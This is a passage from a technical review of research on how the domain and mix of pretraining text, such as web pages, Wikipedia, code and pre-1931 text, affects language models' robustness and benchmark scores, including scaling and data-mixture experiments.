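*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured the gap between models' scores on familiar and unfamiliar text. It split seven datasets by source or topic so that, for example, models fine-tuned on short professional film reviews were tested on long amateur ones. Pretrained models such as BERT often had much smaller gaps than older models without this kind of pretraining. On judging how similar two sentences are, an older network's score fell by over 35% when the type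 of text changed, while RoBERTa scored slightly higher on the new type. BERT fine-tuned on transcribed telephone calls scored 81.4% on calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

RoBERTa had smaller performance gaps between familiar and unfamiliar text than the large version of BERT, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to its larger and more varied pretraining corpus. RoBERTa's training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of corpus size or variety. Corpus size alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because some of the less robust models used GloVe, fixed word embeddings built from about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was trained on about 3 billion. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since larger versions of BERT did not have smaller gaps.

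*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) casts some doubt on the importance of the corpus after fine-tuning. The researchers tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. When they plotted scores on SQuAD against scores on the other datasets, the models fine-tuned in the usual way, to mark the start and end of the answer, all fell on roughly the same line. These included BERT, GPT-2 (whose corpus excluded Wikipedia) and GPT-Neo, which was trained on the Pile. The researchers caution that the models had different corpora, so the result isn't a clean test of architecture. But it is unlikely that corpus and architecture both had large effects that canceled out across so many models.

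Models that answered from an instruction or a few solved examples, without fine-tuning, were well above the line. The best of them scored over 10 points lower on SQuAD than the best fine-tuned model but did about as well on the 15 other datasets. The effective robustness of GPT models fell as they were fine-tuned on more SQuAD questions, from 16 up to 1,024.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia passages evidently specializes a model to those passages and reduces the differences between models with different pretraining. This agrees with the Korean experiments, in which fine-tuning nearly erased large differences between models pretrained on different corpora. Measuring the effect of the pretraining corpus on unfamiliar text therefore requires tests without fine-tuning.

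### Equal error on one text, different error on another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *LLMs on the Line* and gave the strongest evidence so far that the corpus matters. They applied the idea of plotting one score against another to prediction error. During training, a model's error falls on both ordinary text and test questions, and plotting one error against the other gives a curve. The researchers asked which changes to a model move it onto a different curve.

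The researchers collected over 6,000 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. Some came from public models, and the rest from models the team trained from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, C4 or a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. Most of the team's own models had about 420 million parameters and trained on up to 8.4 billion tokens. The team measured error on held-out text from five corpora and on nine tests, including HellaSwag, PIQA, MMLU and two sets of school science questions. For the tests, they used the model's loss on the correct answer, given the question.

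The curves fit a shifted power law:

L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the model's loss on one text, such as held-out web pages, and L_y is the same model's loss on another, such as exam questions. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model trained on that corpus could reach on the two texts, regardless of its size or training time. K and κ set the steepness and bend of the curve. The researchers first estimated E_x and E_y from the way each loss fell as computation increased, then fitted K and κ to the checkpoints.

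An invented example shows what it means for the corpus to choose the curve. Suppose one model learned from educational pages and another from forum threads, and both have a loss of 3.0 on news articles (x). To keep the arithmetic simple, let κ be 1 for both. The other values and the resulting losses on exam questions (y) are:

| Pretraining corpus | K | E_x | E_y | Loss on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
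| Educational pages | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 × (3.0 − 2.0) + 2.5 = 3.7 |
| Forum threads | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 × (3.0 − 2.2) + 2.8 = 4.0 |

The two models predict news equally well, but the first does better on the exam. To reach 3.7 on the exam, the second would need more training, until its loss on news fell to 2.8. A better architecture might get it there sooner, but the relation between its news loss and its exam result would stay the same.

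In the real experiments, changing the corpus moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the Pile moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer had a small effect, as did replacing Llama, a transformer like most current language models, with Mamba, which processes text very differently. Model size, the length of text the model could take in at once, learning rate and weight decay had almost no effect.

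The team also compared individual models after about 8 billion tokens of training. The table gives their losses, where lower is better.

| Corpus and model | FineWeb-Edu text | RefinedWeb text | HellaSwag | PIQA | School science (easy) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, Mamba | 2.90 | 3.77 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu, Llama | 2.90 | 3.74 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
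| Pile, Mamba | 3.32 | 3.76 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| Pile, Llama | 3.32 | 3.77 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4, Mamba | 3.31 | 3.85 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4, Llama | 3.29 | 3.82 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

The models trained on the Pile and those trained on C4 predicted FineWeb-Edu text about equally well. The C4 models were better on HellaSwag and PIQA, and the Pile models were better on science benchmarks and MMLU. Kim and colleagues also found that C4 did best on HellaSwag and PIQA, although they compared it with other web corpora.

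Architecture had some effect. The two FineWeb-Edu models had equal losses on FineWeb-Edu text, but their losses on the science questions differed by 0.46, more than some of the gaps between corpora. The MMLU figures also look unstable. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu that was only an eighth smaller had an MMLU loss of 3.26 instead of 2.14, although its average loss on ordinary text was just 0.09 higher.

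The RefinedWeb column is the most relevant to unfamiliar text, because none of the six models trained on that corpus. Their losses on it differed by at most 0.11. On the Pile's own text, the Pile models had a loss of 2.75 and the others about 4. Training on a corpus therefore helped a model a lot on that kind of text, but gave it almost no advantage on an unfamiliar general crawl. The C4 models did slightly worse than the rest on RefinedWeb. Domain match can't easily explain this, since both corpora are general crawls.

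The study has three limits. First, it compared models trained from scratch on only three corpora. Two consist entirely of web pages and the third does in part, so the results don't show how a model trained only on Wikipedia or tweets would compare. Second, the models were small. Third, the researchers used loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, and a model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still prefer a wrong one. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu, for example, never beat guessing on the harder science questions, even though their losses followed the power law closely.

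Predicting accuracy from loss is risky in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed published results and found that performance on a task closely followed a linear trend only 39% of the time. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, held the corpus fixed and trained models with two arrangements of internal layers. They found that models with equal loss had similar accuracy on several easy tests, whichever arrangement they used. They warn that this link breaks when the corpus changes, but they base the warning on earlier work, not their own experiment.

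### Architectures tuned to one kind of text

Llama and Mamba were both built for general text, which may be why their curves were nearly the same. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested architectures they had tuned to a single kind of text. They tuned the activation function, a simple mathematical function that a network applies to the numbers passing through it. Nearly all models use one of a few standard activation functions, but the researchers let theirs change during a first round of training on one dataset. They then froze it and trained a new model from scratch, on the same dataset or a different one. Only 128 numbers, describing two activation functions, passed from the first round to the second.

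The experiments covered over 6,000 models, with 40 to 120 million parameters, trained on seven datasets: web pages, Wikipedia, children's stories, Shakespeare, Java code, Python code and school mathematics. On all seven, curves tuned to the dataset gave better models than the standard curves did. Curves tuned to scrambled text worked very badly, so the gain came from the structure of the text and not just from how often each token occurs.

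Tuning a curve to one domain often did not help on distant domains. Curves tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard curves on language and code, and most didn't even help with other types of mathematics question. Curves tuned to language usually helped on other language datasets and on code. Those tuned to Wikipedia and Java were the most reliable.

These results qualify the claim that architecture hardly matters. A curve that lowers error on mathematics and raises it on web pages changes the relation between the two errors, which Llama and Mamba did not do. Among language datasets, however, improvements on one mostly came with improvements on the others, as one would expect if a single relation held. The success of the Wikipedia-tuned curves suggests that web and encyclopedia text require much the same way of learning. Teney and colleagues mainly measured prediction error rather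 than performance on downstream tasks, and they don't know whether the gains would hold in larger models.

### What code teaches a language model

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) tested whether training on computer code helps only with programming, as it would if resemblance in subject decided everything. They mixed C4 with code from public repositories in two series of runs. In one, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and raised the share of code from 0 to 90%, so code replaced English. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of English and added up to an equal amount of code. They trained models with 374 million parameters, five times for each mixture.

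One group of experiments tested whether a model can combine familiar pieces in new ways. In COGS, the model turns a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula that records who did what to what. During fine-tuning, it might see "hedgehog" only as the object of a sentence, then meet it as the subject in the test. More code in pretraining generally raised accuracy. The largest gains came on new sentence structures in a version of COGS with simpler formulas, where the fitted lines rise by about 15 to 17 percentage points between no code and all code.

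Training on code made the models better at working out which word filled which role. Because code is full of brackets, the researchers also checked whether the models had just learned to write tidier formulas, but code made almost no difference to how often the brackets balanced.

Code also helped with multiple-choice arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. When code replaced English, the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code and then shrank. But models trained on more code did worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning in a group of related words, and answering general knowledge questions such as how many legs horses have. These scores fell even when the amount of English stayed the same, so a shortage of English can't be the whole explanation.

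Pretraining on code improved performance on COGS, although sentences about hedgehogs have nothing to do with software. Similarity of format predicts this gain better than similarity of subject, since a formula with nested arguments looks a lot like a function call. Code hurt performance on turning active sentences into passive ones, which also requires a model to recombine familiar pieces but produces ordinary English. The benefit apparently depends on the form of the answer as well as the skill involved.

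The average effect of code across all tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The spread across tasks clearly increased, with larger gains on the tasks that benefited most. This fits the finding by Longpre and colleagues that removing code and mathematics barely changed average performance on question answering.

### Generalization or wider coverage

A broad corpus can help a model on unfamiliar text in two ways. The model may generalize, learning skills that apply to kinds of writing it has never seen. Or the corpus may cover so many kinds of writing that it already includes the kind being tested, in which case the text wasn't unfamiliar to the model.

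Research on image models suggests that performance on unfamiliar inputs depends on what the training data covers. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, lost much less accuracy on unusual photographs than models trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that training on a random part of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the amount of data doesn't explain CLIP's advantage, but the kind of data might. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023) point out that earlier comparisons treated ImageNet as familiar data for every model, although CLIP was trained on different data. When they also accounted for accuracy on images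 like those in CLIP's training data, its apparent gain in robustness shrank.

The same problem affects language models. In the question-answering experiments, SQuAD served as the familiar test for models whose pretraining text ranged from an encyclopedia to web pages linked from Reddit. A web-trained model that does better on Reddit passages than its SQuAD score predicts may simply have seen similar text in pretraining. The BETR results also suggest that performance depends on what the pretraining text covers, since choosing pages to suit ten tests brought no gain over unselected text on 39 others.

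Testing generalization requires text that a model can't have seen in training. Some researchers ensure this by training only on old documents. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a modern counterpart on FineWeb, a general web corpus. The project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, confirms that the two models have the same architecture and used the same amount of computation.

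The model trained on pre-1931 text did worse on average than its web-trained counterpart, and the gap was widest on knowledge questions. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were fairly close on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Those skills evidently don't depend on web text specifically, though books and newspapers from before 1931 contain plenty of examples of both.

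Programming is a stricter test, because no one had written a computer program in a modern language by 1930. The researchers showed the models trained on old text several short Python functions and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few, and larger ones solved slightly more. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, did far better.

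In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a similar model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with other models on school science questions and HellaSwag.

| Model | Date of training text | Parameters | School science (easy) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
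| GPT-2, largest version | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3 | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either test. A model that had never seen a video caption or a how-to website did much better than that on HellaSwag, although it needed eight times as many parameters to match GPT-2's score. People were already cracking eggs and washing windows in 1900, and old cookery books and household manuals describe how, so the model's score does not reflect generalization alone.

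Models trained on old text also have disadvantages unrelated to domain. Their corpora come from scanned pages, which software often misreads. Levine and colleagues found that training on such text is only 30% as efficient as training on human-typed versions, though simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. The corpora also aren't perfectly separated from modern text. Levine and colleagues' model has learned that the United Nations exists, presumably from documents with wrong dates or from later introductions to old books. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes, but they doubt that anyone can remove every trace of modern text.

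*Chronologic* (2026) covers the reverse case, testing modern models on old text. Models were given questions about historical writing and had to assign the authentic answer the highest probability. The pre-1931 model led in every category. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than guessing, because they assigned higher probabilities to modern-sounding answers than to authentic ones. Further training on text from the period considerably improved one of the weaker modern models. A broad modern corpus can therefore hurt performance when the answers differ in style. Longpre and colleagues measured an effect of pretraining date over gaps of a few years, which may be a milder form of the same problem.

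Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the choice of corpus matters mainly through coverage, since models gain a lot on the kinds of text their corpus contains and much less on the kinds it lacks. Models also generalize to some extent, as the decoder function and the effect of code on COGS show, but the first effect is modest and the second is patchy.

A more direct test would remove one kind of writing from a web crawl. Researchers could remove all forum threads with classifiers like WebOrganizer's, search for copies the classifiers missed, and replace what they removed with other web pages. They would train one model on this corpus, one on the original crawl and one on Wikipedia, using the same amount of text for each. All three models would then answer questions about forum passages, given a few solved examples but no fine-tuning. The researchers would report accuracy as well as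 loss and also test each model on its own kind of text, as Shi and colleagues recommend for images.

If the model trained without forum threads did nearly as well on forum questions as the model trained with them, and clearly better than the Wikipedia model, it would have learned skills from varied text that carry over to unfamiliar kinds of text. If it did no better than the Wikipedia model, the advantage of web text on forum questions would come from the forum threads it includes. The result may depend on which kind of text the researchers remove. Reviews and blog comments resemble forum threads and could partly replace them, but nothing else on the web looks much like a chess score or a knitting pattern.

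## Whether the effect survives larger models and mixed corpora

The effects of domain are clearest in models trained on one kind of text, or on pages chosen to suit one test. Developers now train much larger models on blends of many sources, which may weaken or even remove the effect. A corpus of several trillion tokens contains some of nearly every kind of public writing, and Gu and colleagues found that a large model can learn rarer facts than a small one. But domain may still matter through how much of each kind of text developers include.

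### Scores of released models

One way to compare the two answers is to study existing models. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 openly released models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each, they recorded its size, number of training tokens, internal design and, where developers had published them, the shares of web, code, books, reference and academic text in its corpus. They then fitted regressions built from decision trees to predict the models' scores on 12 benchmarks.

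Many developers don't publish their pretraining mixtures. To estimate them, Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages from an empty prompt and used a classifier to sort the passages by domain. Where the mixture was known, the share of web-like passages had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of web text in the corpus.

The table shows the average error of the predictions, in percentage points, for models left out of the fitting. In HumanEval, the model writes short programs. In LAMBADA, it supplies the last word of a passage from a novel. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

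| Test | Predicting the median score | Using size and training tokens | Using all recorded features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with five solved examples | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| HellaSwag | 12.26 | 3.93 | 3.18 |
| ARC, hard questions | 13.23 | 4.36 | 3.67 |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| LAMBADA | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

On MMLU, model size and training tokens alone removed two thirds of the error, and adding the other features removed only a little more. This favors the first answer. But newer models tend to have both more training tokens and better data, so some of the effect attributed to token count probably comes from the better data. The other features helped most on LAMBADA, which draws on a single kind of writing.

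Among the data features, the share of code had the clearest association with scores. Models with more code in their corpus did better on HumanEval and worse on ARC, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, and a share of 15% to 25% seemed to balance coding against the other tasks. Models whose output resembled reference text, or contained many questions, did better on ARC. Models whose output resembled web pages did worse on TruthfulQA, perhaps because web pages repeat popular misconceptions. Liu and colleagues highlight no comparable pattern for books.

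These associations are weaker evidence than a retraining experiment, in which researchers change one share of the training mixture and keep everything else the same. Released models differ in many ways at once. For example, Microsoft trained its Phi models on text written by other models, and Phi models produce many question words. If they also do well on science questions, the cause could be the question format, the subject matter or something else about their training. Developers also choose mixtures partly by testing them on popular benchmarks, so a mixture and a good score can both result from the same tuning. Models in the same family often share a corpus, so 92 models represent fewer than 92 mixtures.

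Liu and colleagues make a similar point about causal claims, and they ran a small retraining experiment to check two of their findings. They trained models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, varying the share of code in some and the share of web text in others. About 8% code was best for tests of ordinary language, and 15% to 25% was a reasonable compromise between ordinary language and programming. Results on TruthfulQA generally got worse with more web text, although by one measure the model with 50% web text did slightly better than the one with 30%. The retraining supports the direction of both associations, but only for small models early in training.

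### How much Wikipedia current models see

BERT was trained mostly on Wikipedia, which now makes up a tiny part of most large corpora. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 3.7 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks in a corpus of 3.9 trillion, or just under 0.1%. For the next model in the series, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 2.51 billion out of about 6 trillion, or 0.04%. The developers had 3.69 billion tokens from the two sites but used only about two thirds of them, once each. Web pages make up 76% of the Olmo 3 corpus and academic documents almost 14%.

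The developers expected even valuable small sources to have little effect at this scale and preferred to save them for midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining that uses selected text. The share of such sources in the main corpus may therefore understate their overall weight in training. A shorter run on the same corpus will include even less of Wikipedia. *SwaFlow* (2026) calculates that 2 trillion training tokens would cover about 30% of the corpus's Wikipedia text.

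Some developers instead repeat Wikipedia to give it more weight (up-weighting). For *CamemBERT 2.0*, a pair of French models, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2024) collected 265 billion tokens of web text, 4.7 billion of scientific papers and theses, and 0.5 billion of Wikipedia. They included Wikipedia ten times, which raised its share of the tokens from 0.2% to 1.8%, close to its share of the Pile.

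Ten copies of each Wikipedia article are probably not too many. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) report on over 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce corpus with plentiful general text. They found that the scarce corpus can usefully be repeated 15 to 20 times, whereas the usual rule for a corpus used alone is about four passes. The best number depends on the size of the scarce corpus, the size of the model and the length of training. One of the two French models went through the whole corpus three times, and so saw each Wikipedia article about 30 times, but it was trained to predict hidden words, which seems to tolerate more repetition.

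There is little sign that the extra Wikipedia text helped with encyclopedic questions. On FQuAD, a French counterpart of SQuAD with passages from French Wikipedia, one of the two new models trained with the extra text had an F1 of 80.4, compared with 81.0 for the original CamemBERT, which was trained on web text alone. The other new model, trained on the same corpus to spot replaced words, scored 83.0. Here, too, the training task made more difference than the corpus. However, Antoun and colleagues did not train a version without the repeated Wikipedia text, so other changes could have hidden an effect of the repetition.

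### Marin's 2026 mixture

Marin, an open project at Open Athena, has documented a much larger effort to choose the proportions of its training data. Its biggest model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a plan to train it for about three months on 18 trillion tokens, including scientific text and code. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pretraining finished on November 5, 2026.

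Held describes how the team prepared the text for its latest large run, starting with 152 open datasets that held 25.25 trillion tokens in 18.71 billion documents. Many of these datasets draw on the same web crawls, so the team searched all of them for duplicates and removed 2.13 trillion tokens. It also removed 13.66 billion tokens from documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. This left about 23 trillion tokens, more than the 18 trillion planned for training. The model would therefore train on the average document less than once, and the mixture determines which documents it repeats and which it mostly misses.

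To set the mixture, the team sorted the documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, which gave 200 groups. An embedding model found the topics without human labels. A separate classifier judged quality, with different thresholds for code, prose and mathematics so that, for example, a program doesn't rank low for lacking full sentences. The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different proportions of the groups and used a regression, much as Wettig and colleagues had, to find proportions that should give good benchmark scores.

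These groups don't depend on source, so an encyclopedia article about volcanoes could share a group, and therefore a weight, with a well-written page about volcanoes from a university website. The mixture has no separate weight for reference text. This makes sense if an article's value comes from its subject and quality, but it would miss any benefit from encyclopedic style.

Low-quality pages remain in the mixture as a separate band. Held argues that they are still useful because much of what a model encounters in the world will be messy, which is similar to the argument for varied web text. Marin also used the lower-quality parts of Nemotron-CC for an earlier 32-billion-parameter model.

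Marin's approach assumes that proportions still matter at this scale and benchmarks can show which are best. The result depends on which benchmarks are used, as it did for Wettig and colleagues. *Nemotron-CLIMB* describes a similar search, in which tailoring the mixture to one domain, social science, gave a 5% improvement over random sampling.

### From small runs to large ones

Using small models to choose a mixture only works if the best corpus for a small model is also best for a large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 corpora, including C4, FineWeb-Edu, RefinedWeb and several filtered versions of DCLM-Baseline. On each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each size.

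In a comparison of 25 corpora, the corpus that gave the better 150-million-parameter model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, judged by the average of ten tests. The small models take only about 2% as much computation to train. The order was reversed in about 60 of the 300 pairs. Many of these pairs were probably close, since repeated runs of the largest models could differ by as much as 2 points for some corpora.

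How well small models predicted which corpus would win varied a lot between tests. Very small models were enough to rank the corpora on easy school science questions, but ranking them on HellaSwag took much more computation. On BoolQ, the only one of the ten tests based on Wikipedia passages, even the 1-billion-parameter models barely did better than guessing, and smaller models gave almost no useful information. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy made several tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, much more predictable.

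Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight methods that extrapolate from several small model sizes instead of ranking corpora at one size. In principle, extrapolation can predict when one corpus will overtake another as models grow. For the same amount of computation, none of the eight led to better decisions than ranking at one size. This is good evidence that rankings of large, general corpora are fairly stable up to a billion parameters. We can infer little about Wikipedia from it, because none of the 25 corpora was an encyclopedia, and no two differed only in whether they included one.

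With a small source such as Wikipedia, short runs can be badly misleading. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed ordinary web pages from FineWeb with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia's best-rated articles that holds only 117 million tokens. They looked for the mixture that best predicted unseen WikiText articles. A model reads the small source this many times:

Passes = T × h / n

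How many times a model reads WikiText depends on the length of training, WikiText's share of the mixture, and the size of WikiText. If a developer trained a model on 8 billion tokens with 10% WikiText, the model would read WikiText almost seven times. In a trial run one sixteenth as long, it would read less than half of WikiText once, so the trial would not reveal any harm from repetition.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to shrink the small source in proportion to the run. A trial with a sixteenth of the tokens also uses a sixteenth of the WikiText articles, so the number of passes over them stays the same. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best mixture in the shortest trial and the best mixture in the full run.

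| Model size (parameters) | Trial with all of WikiText | Trial with WikiText cut to match |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 | 55 |
| 124 million | 65 | 20 |
| 345 million | 75 | 10 |
| 757 million | 75 | 5 |
| 1.17 billion | 85 | 10 |

For the largest model, the ordinary trial's estimate of the best share of WikiText was off by 85 percentage points. Because the best share falls as training gets longer, it must have been at least 85% in the trial and at most 15% in the full run. The remedy worked well for all but the smallest model. Results were similar for abstracts of biomedical papers.

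This helps explain why Wikipedia's share has shrunk in current corpora. The best share of WikiText fell mainly because the text ran out, and it changed far less when the number of passes over the text stayed the same. Encyclopedic text was apparently still the most useful for predicting encyclopedia articles, but there was too little of it. If so, Wikipedia's small share of a large corpus is poor evidence that scale has made domain unimportant. But Zhou and colleagues measured prediction error only on text like the small source, and a developer who also cares about other text would want less WikiText from the start.

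### Splitting one model into specialists

In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large, general model learns every domain as well as specialized models do. They trained one model on general web text, copied it, and continued training each copy on a different domain. To create the domains, they divided the DCLM web corpus into groups of similar documents, usually 16. A program sends each question to the specialist whose group has the nearest center.

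The total amount of training is:

Total tokens = D + K × D′

Here D is the number of tokens of shared training, K the number of specialists, and D′ the number of tokens for each specialist. A token of shared training helps every domain a little, while a token of specialist training mainly helps one. With 16 domains, splitting becomes worthwhile when a token of specialist text lowers the error in its domain more than 16 times as much as another token of general text would. If much training remains, it can be better to split later than that.

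For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a budget of 720 billion tokens, the best split was about 340 billion tokens of shared training and about 24 billion for each specialist. Each specialist therefore learned from about half as much text as a single model trained on the whole budget, but together the specialists averaged 1.5% to 2% higher accuracy on eight question-answering tests. The gain was similar with 2.7 billion parameters. On five specialized collections from the Pile, including legal text, computer code and biomedical papers, perplexity was 9.3% lower on average.

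At 1.3 billion parameters, specialist models with no shared training did much worse than a single general model. After a short period of shared training, using four domains worked best, while 16 or 64 gave poor results. After a longer period, 16 domains worked as well as four.

Both answers get some support from this work. The gain shows that domain still matters within a broad web corpus, since the specialists had the same design as the single model. But larger models needed more general text before splitting helped. At 2.7 billion parameters, with the same amount of computation, the best plan spent about 63% of the tokens on shared training, compared with 47% at 1.3 billion. Seto and colleagues' formula for prediction error also includes an extra penalty for a model that has to cover every domain:

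Penalty = E / [(1 + (N/a)^b) × (1 + (D′/c)^d)]

N is the number of parameters, and every other letter except D′ is a constant the researchers fitted to their results. If b and d are positive, the penalty shrinks as the model grows or trains on more specialist text. The full formula, fitted to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, predicted the losses of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of only 0.012. If the trend continues, specialist models should have a smaller advantage over very large general models, but the experiments tested only much smaller models.

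The comparison also isn't entirely even, because sixteen specialists take 16 times as much storage as one model, although only one handles each question. Using only the two most relevant specialists for each test lowered average accuracy by about half a point to one point. Even a single test seems to draw on several domains, which may be why broad corpora are so hard to beat on benchmarks.

### What remains untested at the largest scale

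There seems to be no public experiment near the scale of Marin's largest model that varies only the domain of the pretraining text. Training that model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate, counting only active parameters. The largest models in DataDecide took about 7 × 10²⁰, roughly 3,500 times fewer. Pythia, the largest of the earlier sets of models that Magnusson and colleagues list as comparing corpora, used up to 2 × 10²² operations, but it compared only versions of the Pile with and without duplicates.

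Accurate forecasts for a large model can't replace such an experiment. Hall reports that an earlier Marin model with 129 billion parameters finished within 1% of its predicted loss. The team could therefore predict the result of the mixture it chose, but another mixture might have given a better result. The BETR finding that larger models benefit from lighter filtering is a reason to doubt that the best proportions for small models are also best for large ones.

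The tests leave a second gap, because neither the 12 benchmarks in the regression nor the ten in DataDecide include tweets or closed-book questions like those in TriviaQA. They mostly cover science, everyday situations, reasoning and code. These studies therefore show that the mixture affects scores in general, but they don't directly test either half of the common claim about web text and Wikipedia.

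These studies also don't show what happens after instruction training, the further training on requests and good answers that turns a base model into an assistant. Liu and colleagues excluded models that had been through it, and DataDecide consists of base models. Other evidence is mixed. Fine-tuning nearly erased the differences between corpora in the Korean experiments but not in DatologyAI's. Because instruction training covers many tasks, it may narrow differences in how well models follow a question's format more than differences in which rare facts they know.

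A test partway through a large training run might need less compute. According to Dial's record of the Marin run, the team changed the mixture during training, once in an update and again for a second phase. When making such a change, developers could copy the model and train each copy on a different share of Wikipedia or forum text, keeping the rest of the mixture in proportion. They could then test both copies on obscure facts and casual writing, before and after the same instruction training. This would show only the effect of a late change in the mixture, but in a model of the size that people use.
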